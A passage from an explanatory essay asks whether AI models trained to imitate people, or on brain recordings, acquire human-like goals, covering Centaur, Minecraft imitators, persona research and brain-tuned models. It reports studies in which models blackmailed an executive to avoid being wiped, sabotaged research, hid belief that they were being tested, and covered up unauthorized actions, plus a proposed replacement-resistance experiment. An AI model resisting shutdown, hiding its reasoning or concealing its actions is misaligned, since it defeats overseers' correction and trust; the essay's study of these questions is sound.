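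Binz and colleagues had found a more favourable result on the horizon task. In their simulations, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points against 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much. In the two-step task, some simulated players repeated what had worked, some planned, and some did a mixture, as people do. The teams used different measures, and similar average scores can come from different patterns of play. The disagreement about exploration is harder to explain, because the horizon task is designed to measure exploration.

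Some of these failures may arise because Centaur uses earlier choices to predict the next one. A person's earlier choices help predict what that person will do next, but when Centaur is given its own choices, a chance run of repeats resembles the choices of someone who tends to repeat, so the model repeats again. The same feedback loop causes driving models trained by behavioural cloning to veer off the road.

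Binz has conceded part of the criticism. Asked whether Centaur pointed to a new theory of the mind, he told the New York Times that it "doesn't really do that yet, at least not out of the box" (Zimmer, 2025). Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, notes that an early draft presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, a claim the published paper toned down. Pirolli thinks Centaur is heading away from a unified theory of cognition, towards a model of behaviour with no cognition in it. Centaur's creators had not replied to questions from Live Science when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Hughes's report on Liu and Ding's findings.

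### Small models and unfamiliar experiments

Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. On new participants in familiar experiments, model size made little difference. With large enough adapters, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters. Their eight main models differed by only 0.028 in log loss.

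On eighteen experiments that weren't in the training data, the same eight models differed by 0.244, and the larger ones did better. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model not trained on Psych-101. So most of the fine-tuned models had learned a good deal about how people behave in the 160 training experiments, but little of it carried over to others.

A model that had recovered the human process should also predict behaviour in unfamiliar experiments, because the participants used the same minds in every experiment. The results therefore count against the idea that fitting familiar experiments well is enough to recover that process. They don't settle whether much larger models, or a wider range of experiments, would get closer. Oh and Gobet varied the number of participants but always kept all 160 experiments, so they couldn't measure the effect of more variety. They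 recommend using such models to estimate how predictable people are in a familiar task, so that psychologists can see how much their own theories still fail to explain.

### Using an imitator to find the process

Binz and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason in writing, to explain people's choices in an experiment. Participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Its proposed explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. On a standard measure where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

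The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted much better than the rule. In these, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of counting the ratings and trusting the best expert. The new rule scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and it fits on one line:

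probability of choosing A ∝ exp(β × [σ × (A's score, favouring the best experts) + (1 − σ) × (A's number of positive ratings)])

In this formula, σ sets the balance between the two strategies and β sets how consistently the person follows them. Researchers used Centaur to guide their search, but the formula is the proposed description of the human process, and they did not have to find it inside the network.

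In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) automated the whole search for theories, again using choices between products. In each of 25 rounds, language-model agents designed experiments to distinguish between two rival theories, ran them on participants simulated by Centaur, and rewrote whichever theory did worse. The researchers then tested the two final theories on ten experiments with real people. The better one predicted the share of people choosing each product with a typical error of about 14 percentage points, compared with 33 for the better of the two starting theories. Theories found by running the same search on real people did only slightly better, even though they came from those same ten experiments.

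This result is striking given Centaur's faults. The team included Jagadish, who helped to build Centaur, and Strittmatter, one of the critics who found that it played unlike people. Their explanation is that the search only needs simulated participants who favour the right theory over its rival, which is easier than getting every choice right. The task also suited Centaur because it was close to one in Psych-101. Each choice was independent and participants got no feedback, so the model's trouble with long sessions never arose. Centaur has therefore captured some real regularities in how people weigh evidence, at least near its training data, though it might produce them through a different process than people use.

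### Agents cloned from play and computer use

Laboratory choice tasks are short and come with instructions, whereas recordings of games and computer use run for hours and often show people pursuing goals they set themselves.

OpenAI's Video PreTraining, which Baker and colleagues described in 2022, was an early large example. They paid people to play about 2,000 hours of Minecraft and recorded their keyboard and mouse inputs. They used these recordings to label about 70,000 hours of online video by the method that Standard Intelligence later used for FDM-1. The model trained to imitate that video received no rewards, but it hunted animals and ate them, chopped down trees, cut the logs into planks and built a crafting table, which takes a practised player about 1,000 actions.

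Players in online videos do these things all the time, in roughly this order, and the screen usually shows which step comes next. A network that had learned patterns such as "people with logs make planks" could therefore produce much of this behaviour, which looks planned, without representing the table as a goal.

The model had learned skills and habits from the recordings. The team then used reinforcement learning to give it a goal, rewarding it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. Making one takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes, and the resulting agent did so in about 2.5% of its ten-minute games.

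More recent agents extend the method from one game to many, or to computers in general. FDM-1, for instance, learned from a far larger collection of screen recordings. Recordings of office work, such as those Meta wanted from its staff, would cover tasks that rarely appear in public video. The best evidence about process is still that Yue and colleagues' larger game-playing agents relied more on the right cues, but this is weak evidence about goals.

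Learning people's aims also does little to improve a model's score under cloning. A model that makes twenty predictions a second makes 12,000 in a ten-minute game. If the player decides where to go next a dozen times, those decisions account for 0.1% of the predictions. Between them, the model can predict that the player will keep going in the same direction. Longer recordings and models with longer memories should help, since an aim that affects an afternoon's work leaves more traces than one that affects a few seconds.

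### What would show a goal

None of these results shows that an imitator has goals of its own. Psychologists have a good test for this in animals, called outcome devaluation. After a rat has learned to press a lever for food, experimenters make it want that food less, for instance by feeding it until it is full. They do this away from the lever, then return the rat to the lever, which no longer delivers anything. A rat that was pressing to get the food immediately presses less, while a rat that was pressing out of habit carries on.

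A version of this test for the Minecraft imitator would change the game so that tables were made from stone instead of planks, and would show the model the new recipe. An agent aiming for a table should then look for stone. The change must be new to every recorded player, and people would have to play the altered game too, because they also act out of habit.

Experimenters could test whether Centaur acts on a goal by changing the instructions from winning points to losing them and letting it play a whole session with no human choices in the prompt to contradict the new aim. If it started choosing the worse machine, and switched when the other machine became the worse one, it would be acting on a goal and not just continuing a pattern. But that goal would have come from the instructions, as it does in almost every Psych-101 transcript, where the experimenter tells participants what to aim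 for.

If a model has a disposition of its own, it should show that disposition without being prompted and across dissimilar tasks. A cautious person, for example, tends to be somewhat careful both with gambles and in a game where each pump of a balloon earns money but a burst loses it all. Researchers could check whether a simulated player who is careful in one task is also careful in the other, and whether changing the same part of the network's activity shifts both. Psych-101 is poor training data for this because it contains no examples of one person's caution carrying over between experiments. As Oh and Gobet point out, individuals in the dataset can't be followed from one experiment to another.

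## Human-like dispositions in language models trained on online text

Centaur learned from choices people made in short laboratory tasks. Language models learn mostly from what people have written online, and the chatbots built from them often behave in human-like ways. This behaviour might come from the human text, from later training, or from leading test questions.

It is also unclear what inside the network produces the behaviour. It could be a persona whose human-like traits control what the chatbot does, or a mechanism that predicts what a character with those traits would do but is itself quite unlike a person. The experiments that come closest to distinguishing these possibilities change a model's training text and measure the effect.

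### Emotional language

Claude models express distress when users keep asking for harmful material, and joy after fixing a difficult bug. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if panicking while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning tended to get worse when it did. Marks and colleagues, who collect these cases, know of nothing in Claude's later training that would directly reward such language. That training could still be a source, because Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which guides it, suggests that encouraging some human-like qualities may be desirable. Gemini's panic is better evidence that the source is human text, since developers are unlikely to reward something that seems to make a model play worse.

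A language model's emotional words may not reflect anything similar inside the network. *Whether, Not Which* found that emotion is detectable in a network's activity even before post-training, but a detectable pattern may have no effect on what the model does. A stronger test is steering, in which researchers strengthen or weaken a pattern while the model writes to see whether its behaviour changes.

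Most of the steering results that Marks and colleagues describe concern traits rather than emotions. In a 2025 study, researchers found patterns for "evil", flattery and making things up, and each could cause the matching behaviour. The "evil" pattern broke down into smaller ones for insults, conspiracy theories and psychological manipulation. These also appeared when the network read human text on those subjects. OpenAI compared 35 pairs of good and bad answers that a misaligned model had given to the same prompts. The internal features that best separated the good answers from the bad included some related to "outrage" and "alarm", which are at least close to emotions.

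These results support the view that the persona is made from human material, because the network uses some of the same patterns to process text about a cruel person and to act like one. They don't rule out that the underlying predictor is unlike a human, since such a predictor would also need a good concept of cruelty to imitate a cruel person. Marks and colleagues add that researchers may recognise patterns learned from human text more easily than others, so the evidence could be biased towards the human-like parts.

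### Preferences and impatience

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then fitted an average score μ and a variance σ² to each outcome, so that the probability of preferring x to y is

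P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead equal to the square root in the formula gives about 84%. If the scores predict choices that the researchers held back, the preferences are consistent.

Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, and the scores predicted 94% of held-out choices on average.

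Consistent answers don't help decide whether a model has a human-like persona or is a predictor unlike people, though. Consistency isn't especially human, since *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which ChatGPT made more coherent budgeting decisions than people did. How consistent a model seems may also depend on the method. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), other researchers found that the apparent consistency of a model's values depends strongly on how they ask. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that models' choices under uncertainty describe their later actions substantially better than their stated preferences do.

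Some of the preferences look alien. GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. But the method can turn a slight preference into a large exchange rate. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that N lives have a score of

U(N) = a ln N + b

with a and b fitted separately for each country. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.1 for both countries and b is 0.23 higher for Japan. If the square root in the first formula is 1, the model chooses Japan only 59% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal. Yet it takes ten American lives to match one Japanese life, because multiplying N by ten adds only 0.23 to the score. A model that mostly ignores the numbers would therefore seem to have extreme values. The tenfold rate is weak evidence of an alien mind.

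The clearest human bias in the study is impatience. The researchers offered $1,000 now or between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of one to sixty months. Someone who discounted the future at a constant rate would take the same percentage off for every extra month. People tend instead to follow a hyperbola, in which value falls steeply at first and then more slowly:

value now = amount / (1 + k × months)

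With k at 0.1, $1,300 in four months is worth $929 now, so the person takes $1,000 today. If both payments are delayed by two more years, the $1,300 is worth $342 now and the $1,000 is worth $294, so the same person prefers to wait for the larger payment. GPT-4o's choices followed a hyperbola closely, and the curve fitted the choices of larger models better. Every choice included an immediate payment, so the experiment didn't test for this reversal of preference.

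A language model has no living expenses, so its impatience probably comes from human text or from the people who rated its answers. But a network that only predicted how people answer such questions would give the same curve, so this result doesn't favour a human-like persona over a predictor that is unlike a human either.

Larger models also had more similar preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to shared pretraining data. Later training probably matters too. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) compares the values Claude expressed in 300,000 real conversations. Each Claude model had somewhat different character training, and Anthropic hopes eventually to connect differences in values to differences in training.

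### Blackmail in a staged office

In 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it called agentic misalignment, in which models acting on their own do serious harm in fictional dilemmas. In one scenario, a model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns that the company is about to wipe it, and that Kyle, the man responsible, is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes took actions such as threatening to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the wipe. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

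Using blackmail to avoid being wiped resembles a fear of death, but models that did so often explained instead that being wiped would stop them from serving their goal. An agent with almost any goal has that reason to keep running, so the blackmail alone is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer account of Anthropic's work on the problem, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as AI characters in such stories do. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This favours the explanation that the model is acting out a persona, since a survival drive in the network itself shouldn't depend on a name.

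However, the persona may be based more on science fiction than on real people. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about not revealing its "secret goal", it continued with "making paperclips", a common goal in stories about AI takeovers. Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that Claude's later training encouraged that goal.

The design of the test may also have shaped the results. Willison (2026) quotes an unnamed member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point of the exercise was to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". This is a reasonable aim for a demonstration, but a scenario written for drama is a poor guide to how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

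Models may also notice that a test is staged. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of a model to translate the original's internal activity into English. The translations indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was taking a test without saying so. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, signs of this belief appeared more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never wrote about it. The signs also appeared 4% of the time in ordinary use, where there was no test, so the difference between some evaluations and ordinary use may be small.

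A model that suspects a test might play along with the scenario or behave better than usual, so both good and bad scores are hard to interpret. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in this evaluation, but *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

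### Changing what a model reads about AI

Finished chatbots differ in many ways, which makes it hard to trace a disposition to its source. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training models from scratch and varying only the text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

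One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, a filter removed about 9% of the pretraining documents, including most discussion of AI along with unflattering portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, written by other language models, in which AI systems faced serious temptations and either gave in or resisted.

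The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 dilemmas with two options. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the assistant's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option.

| Text about AI in the training data | Dilemmas covered by the synthetic documents | Other dilemmas |
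|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, and so would one that always picked the first option, because the researchers presented the options in both orders. The rise from 45% to 51% is therefore weak evidence that stories about bad AI make models worse, since the model's choices might only have become closer to random. The lower scores after filtering are better evidence that ordinary web discussion of AI does some harm. The fall to 9% is too large to explain by random choice, and it carried over to dilemmas that the documents didn't cover, although those also came from writing on AI safety.

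The researchers then gave all four models the same post-training, on more than two million conversations. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories of bad AI also behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away once a model represents it clearly.

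These experiments show that training text can cause a disposition and that the effect can survive some later training. But the text that had this effect was about AI, and the models hardly differed on a test of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness, though the model trained on the good examples scored lower than the ordinary one on Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

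Agreeableness did not rise, as it probably would have if training on text about well-behaved AI had produced a generally kinder character. The results fit a narrower change in what the network predicts an AI will do when the stakes are high. This is evidence for some kind of persona, but not an especially human one, and a predictor with no motives could have learned to make the same predictions. The models were also small and chose between two written options, so their scores don't show what a capable agent would do with real tools.

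### Narrow training with broad effects

Other experiments further train a finished model on one narrow behaviour. Training on insecure code can make a model produce hostile replies in unrelated conversations, and Marks and colleagues describe a similar effect from training on wrong answers to medical questions. In a stranger but harmless example, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century.

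The bird names and the number of states are connected only because someone who used those names probably lived when there were that many states. The result is good evidence that a network infers what sort of speaker would have produced its training examples. It doesn't show that this speaker has motives, because a predictor could infer a document's date in the same way.

The evidence for a persona is stronger when researchers find a representation of the inferred character inside the network. In a 2025 study of GPT-4o, one internal feature became more active after narrow training had made the model broadly misaligned. Strengthening the feature made misaligned behaviour more common, and suppressing it had the opposite effect. The feature had also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the training seems to have brought out a kind of character that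 the network already represented.

In its shorter statement of the persona theory, Anthropic describes a Claude model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then also expressed a wish for world domination. This case matters more in practice than the bird example, since reinforcement learning can reward cheating by accident. Training on text about well-behaved AI may not prevent such changes, as Tice and colleagues found that it didn't protect their models against the broad effects of narrow training.

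### When good training carries over

Training a model on one bad habit can change its whole character. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effect of training on a good habit depends on what the examples contain. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant could have blackmailed somebody or done something similar but didn't. The model's average rate of misbehaviour on three staged tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the assistant explaining its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this text it fell to about 1%.

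A different set of examples, in which the user faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, worked as well with 1/28 as much text. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the rate was 19%.

Anthropic also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI characters behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Tice and colleagues had much less success with fiction, which included a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. Their models were much smaller, and Anthropic's stories also described the characters' reasons and feelings.

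If the model had learned only habits, examples close to the test should have helped the most. Examples of advice about other people's problems worked better, which suggests that the model had learned something more general and favours a persona with values. However, a model that has learned to write out ethical reasons will tend to continue with an action that fits them, and an unlike predictor could do this too. After the constitution training, the model also gave different answers about what Claude believes and what "you" believe, which counts against a complete persona. Claude Opus 4.5 still showed that gap.

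Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He leads research on the inner workings of models at Anthropic and helped to write the persona theory. He wrote that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts, and reported that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

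The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues succeeded mostly on older models and a few kinds of staged test, and their first attempt generalised poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on staged temptations, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. If such narrow effects are common, they are evidence against a single persona whose traits control everything the model does. They are weaker evidence against a looser persona, since people can also be honest at work and dishonest at home.

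The persona theory can partly explain why bad habits seem to spread more easily than good ones. In the earlier example, a malicious programmer slips a security hole into 30% of answers and a careful one into 0.1%, so one hole favours the malicious programmer by 300 to 1. But the malicious programmer still writes clean code 70% of the time, so a clean answer favours the careful one by only about 1.4 to 1, and it takes sixteen clean answers to cancel one hole. An explained refusal would likewise be more informative than a silent one, because an indifferent assistant might ignore a chance to blackmail somebody but would be less likely to explain why blackmail is wrong. This can't be the whole explanation, since developers train on far more than sixteen good examples.

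Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, provide more direct evidence that what a model learns from examples depends on its earlier training. They trained models on documents about how an AI should behave, then fine-tuned them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if the documents differed. This favours the persona theory over the idea that fine-tuning only adds habits, but a predictor without values of its own could also use the documents to infer which character to simulate.

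### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could apply the same idea to an ordinary human trait by training two models from scratch on text that almost never mentions AI. In the first model's text, people who double-check their sums tend to cling to their jobs, while careless people hand theirs over cheerfully. The second model's text reverses these pairings. Each trait appears about equally often in both texts, so only the combinations differ. The researchers would then fine-tune both models identically to be assistants that double-check their sums, using data that never mentions replacement.

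The test should be routine enough that it doesn't look like a test. Partway through a bookkeeping task, the assistant learns that another system will take over the next day and has to write notes for it. If reluctance to be replaced comes from the later training or from the test, both models should leave equally good notes. If only the first model leaves out information its successor needs, the reluctance must have come from the text about people it was trained on.

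A second stage would look for the motive. Researchers would give the first model a way to stay on that nobody in its training text ever had, such as a setting that cancels its replacement. They would also find the pattern of activity that appears when the network reads about people clinging to their jobs, and repeat the test with that pattern suppressed. They would then suppress an unrelated pattern to check that the interference alone doesn't change the result.

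If the model only withholds notes, as people in its training text did, and ignores the new setting, it is probably imitating familiar behaviour without the motive. If it uses the setting to cancel its replacement, but stops when researchers suppress the pattern, a human-like reluctance is probably controlling its behaviour. If it still cancels its replacement with the pattern suppressed, something other than the persona's reluctance is causing the behaviour, which would fit the idea that the underlying predictor is not human-like and has its own aims.

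## Models trained on brain recordings

The case for training on neural data is that brain recordings could reveal goals and reasoning that behaviour hides. They might distinguish the two cashiers in the earlier example, the honest woman and the man who knows about the camera. For example, his attention may jump to the camera whenever the till is open, while hers stays on the change. A model would still have to adopt the goals and reasoning found in the recordings, which may be harder than detecting them.

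### An average brain

In 2017 an online commentator known as starspawn0 suggested that brain recordings might be an unexpected route to human-level AI. Gwern Branwen developed the idea in *WBE and DRL* (2018), short for whole brain emulation and deep reinforcement learning. Branwen pointed out that developers could train an ordinary network and use brain recordings as extra data to guide it. This is an alternative to the two ways people usually imagine building an artificial mind, which are training a network from scratch and copying one brain neuron by neuron.

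He thought that each brain runs its own version of one general procedure, and that a network could learn this procedure by matching many brains rather than copying one particular person. Researchers would scan many people as they looked at the same images, then train the network to match each person's brain activity in turn. With enough people, the network should adapt quickly to anyone new. He also suggested using brain activity as a reward for qualities that people find hard to label, such as fairness or a feeling of safety.

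Branwen suspected that larger amounts of ordinary data would usually work better, but he found it striking that EEG could help a model to classify music or images at all.

### Learning from a teacher's inner workings

Branwen compares this approach to distillation, in which one network (the student) learns from another (the teacher). In the simplest form, the student learns only to reproduce the teacher's outputs. In a richer form, it also sees the teacher's internal activity:

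loss = output error + λ × ‖M·h(student) − h(teacher)‖²

Here h is each network's list of internal activity values for the same input, M is a matrix of weights that converts one list into the other, and λ sets how much the match counts.

The second term helps when several procedures would give the same outputs on the training data. Suppose a teacher network approves loans to people whose debts are below a limit, and in the training data those people all have high incomes while everyone else has a low one. A student network trained only on the decisions could learn to use either debt or income. But if the teacher's internal activity rises and falls with the exact amount of debt, training on that activity pushes the student to track debt, which makes it more likely to refuse a high-income applicant who owes too much.

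Training the student to match the teacher's inner state makes it more likely, but not certain, that the student will decide by debt. The student could compute debt in one part of the network, which satisfies the second term, and keep deciding by income in another. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to transfer goals, because matching a teacher's inner state doesn't force the student to use that state when it acts.

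Training a model on a brain is also much less convenient than training it on another network. Engineers can read every value inside a network, but a single point in an fMRI image combines signals from hundreds of thousands of neurons.

### Implants from kind people

One proposal, posted on an online forum, would apply distillation to people by training a neural network on recordings from brain implants. Its author thinks this is probably the fastest way to get a passable copy of a person. For safety, developers would choose kind donors and exclude psychopaths. The author argues that the resulting models would be aligned because they would be near-copies of those donors.

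A lot depends on what the recordings miss. Suppose a kind donor receives an insulting email, types a cruel reply and deletes it. If the electrodes pick up her anger but not whatever stopped her from sending the reply, a model trained on the recordings could predict most of her day correctly and still lack her restraint. The author accepts that a damaged copy might lose its empathy or its sanity.

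The author would settle for electrodes that barely penetrate the brain, but concedes that some of the interesting activity lies deeper. Byrnes traces human desires to the hypothalamus and brainstem, deep in the brain. If he is right, electrodes near the surface would record many effects of a donor's kindness but miss its source. Choosing donors for their kindness would also be hard, because surgeons mostly implant electrodes for medical reasons, such as epilepsy or paralysis, and few healthy people would volunteer for brain surgery.

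One reader thought such a model would be more like a ghost than a copy, fixed as the donor was when training ended. The author replied that a model that can't learn also can't go mad, and that later recordings could update it. Someone else suggested that developers need only a person's preferences, not the whole person, and could extract them from a network trained to predict MEG readings, then give them to a more capable system to pursue. A critic answered that people's preferences aren't well defined enough for this, so the more capable system would probably exploit the errors in whatever the developers extracted.

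The proposal includes a sensible first experiment, using artificial teachers before brain data. Researchers would give a student network only a noisy, partial view of its teacher's activity, like the view a scanner gives of a brain. They could also build a goal into the teacher that never affects its outputs in training. If students didn't pick up that goal even from a clean view of the teacher's activity, there would be little reason to expect such a goal to transfer from a brain.

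### Donoso's two methods

Donoso treats a person's actions as a projection of their brain activity. He writes A(t) for the actions over time, B(t) for the brain activity, and B\*(t) for the part of that activity that a scanner records. He hypothesizes that B\* contains things that never appear in A. He doesn't propose to copy any person.

Although actions come from the brain, a brain recording can reveal less about the brain than actions do, just as a photograph taken through thick fog can reveal less about an object than its shadow does. Whether B\* adds anything to A therefore has to be tested separately for each signal. Donoso offers some reasons for optimism. Activity in the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, is associated with expected reward, and activity in part of the prefrontal cortex with value and confidence. If somebody hesitates over a word, such signals might show whether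 they were torn between alternatives, which the finished sentence doesn't.

His first method, reinforcement learning from human brain, extends the usual way of training chatbots on ratings. In the usual method, people rate answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. Donoso adds a brain signal to the score. The model maximises the average of

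r(x, y) + α·V(x, y) − β·ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

where x is the question, y is the answer and r is the predicted rating. V is a signal from brain regions involved in valuing things, and α sets its weight. The last term is a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the model's choices (π) depart from those of a reference model (π_ref).

Suppose a user asks whether to lend her brother money for the third time. The model could reply bluntly that he probably won't pay it back, or soothe her by praising her generosity. Raters give both replies a score of 1, but the valuation signal is −0.5 for the blunt reply and 0.5 for the soothing one. The reference model gives each reply half the time. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the objective is calculated as follows.

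| Share of soothing replies | Average rating | Brain bonus | KL penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 88% | 1 | 0.076 | 0.033 | 1.043 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.100 | 0.069 | 1.031 |

The best share of soothing replies is 88%, because the brain signal multiplies their odds by e^(0.2 × 1 / 0.1), or about 7.4. Without the signal, the share would stay at 50%.

So the signal can break a tie between answers, but it may favour the wrong one. Donoso notes that the prefrontal region in question values all sorts of goods on a common scale, so one can't tell from a high reading whether a reply was wise or merely pleasant. He counts it as an advantage that some of these signals arise automatically, without the rater's intention. But people often overrule their first reaction after thinking it over. If the raters enjoyed the soothing reply but decided on reflection that it was no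 better, the brain bonus would still reward it for the reaction they had set aside.

Even if the valuation signal were perfect, a model trained on it would learn only which replies raise the signal in the rater. It wouldn't acquire the rater's goals, much as a waiter can learn which dishes his customers like without wanting to eat them himself.

The second method, chain of thought from human brain, applies to reasoning. A person works through a problem one step at a time while a scanner records regions involved in planning and control. For a candidate step z after the reasoning so far, h, the model maximises the average of

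r(x, h, z) − γ·E(x, h, z) − β·ln(π(z|x, h) / π_ref(z|x, h))

where E is a brain signal that suggests the step is unreliable, and γ sets its weight. Suppose a mathematician approves a line of a proof but has a flicker of doubt. The penalty would push the model towards other ways of continuing. If nearly every continuation produced doubt, the model could go back a step and try another approach.

This is closer to transferring a process, because the signal concerns how a person reasons rather than how much they like the result. But activity in the same regions also varies with attention and motivation, so a sound step might look doubtful because the reader is tired. Asking the mathematician how sure she is would provide similar information more cheaply.

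Donoso works for Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, a company in Lausanne, so he may have a commercial interest in the idea. His paper is theoretical and tests neither method.

### Pleasing a predictor

Training a chatbot involves far more answers than anyone could read in a scanner. Donoso therefore expects developers to train a second model to predict the brain signal, and to use its predictions in place of measurements. He suggests TRIBE v2, Meta's model of brain responses, as a starting point for experiments, but warns that existing predictors may not cover the signals involved in valuing or reasoning.

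The chatbot would then learn to give answers with high predicted signals, even when the predictions are wrong. Suppose the predictor's errors are spread three times as widely as the real differences between answers. If the errors and the real differences are independent and both follow a bell curve, only a tenth of an answer's predicted advantage is real on average. An answer with a predicted signal 4 points above the mean would really be about 0.4 points above it. Because training favours answers with unusually high predictions, it would mostly reward the predictor's mistakes.

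Reward models trained on ordinary ratings have this weakness too, but it is likely to be worse for brain signals, which are noisier and come from fewer people. It is also harder to notice, because people can see that a chatbot's answer doesn't deserve its high rating by reading it, but they can't tell how it would affect someone else's prefrontal cortex. Developers would have to scan new people from time to time to check that the signal actually rises.

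One of Donoso's alternatives looks safer. The reward model would learn to predict brain signals alongside ratings, but the chatbot would be scored only on the ratings. The recordings could then help the reward model learn what people value without becoming a training target for the chatbot.

### Tuning on people who read and listen

Most experiments have used a simpler method. Researchers take a trained network, add a layer that predicts brain activity from the network's activity, and fine-tune the whole model on brain recordings.

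An early example is *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models* (Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe, 2019), which tuned Google's language model BERT on brain recordings of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. The fMRI data came from nine people and the MEG data from eight. The words appeared one at a time for half a second each, and the chapter took about 43 minutes. Tuning improved BERT's predictions of brain activity, especially in language areas. A model tuned on one person also predicted other people's brain activity better than the original BERT did, so it had learned something common to different people.

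Tuning hardly changed how well BERT handled language. On a standard set of tests, a version tuned on MEG and then on fMRI improved on 11 of 13 scores, nine of them by half a point or less. The largest gain was 4.4 points, or about twelve more correct answers on a test with only 277 questions. Schwartz and colleagues conclude only that the tuning did no harm.

Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, found larger effects. They tuned three speech models on fMRI recordings from eight people who each listened to 6.4 hours of stories. For two of the models, the match with activity in brain regions that process meaning rose by 30%. All three improved on most of the language tasks, such as recognising speech and identifying types of sentence. The exception was recognising a speaker's emotion, where one model got slightly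 better and two slightly worse.

Their controls make this the best evidence that a model can learn something useful from brain recordings. When they paired the same recordings with the wrong stretches of audio, the gains disappeared, so extra training alone can't explain them. But tuning the speech models to match a text model's internal activity also helped, on the same two tasks where brain recordings helped most, which suggests that the useful information isn't unique to brains. The recordings may have supplied knowledge about the meaning of words that the speech models lacked and that text provides far more easily.

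Other studies have found similar gains with different people and equipment. *Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models* (Negi, Oota and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of bilingual people reading stories, and Donoso cites it as showing improvements with only six participants. *RABBiT* (2026) describes a tuned model that predicts the responses of people it has few or no recordings of. In *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026), tuning on fMRI improved predictions of recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain. The models are therefore learning more than features specific to one person or scanner. But they are learning how people understand language, and kind and cruel people may understand a story in much the same way.

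### Images, and a cheaper way to get there

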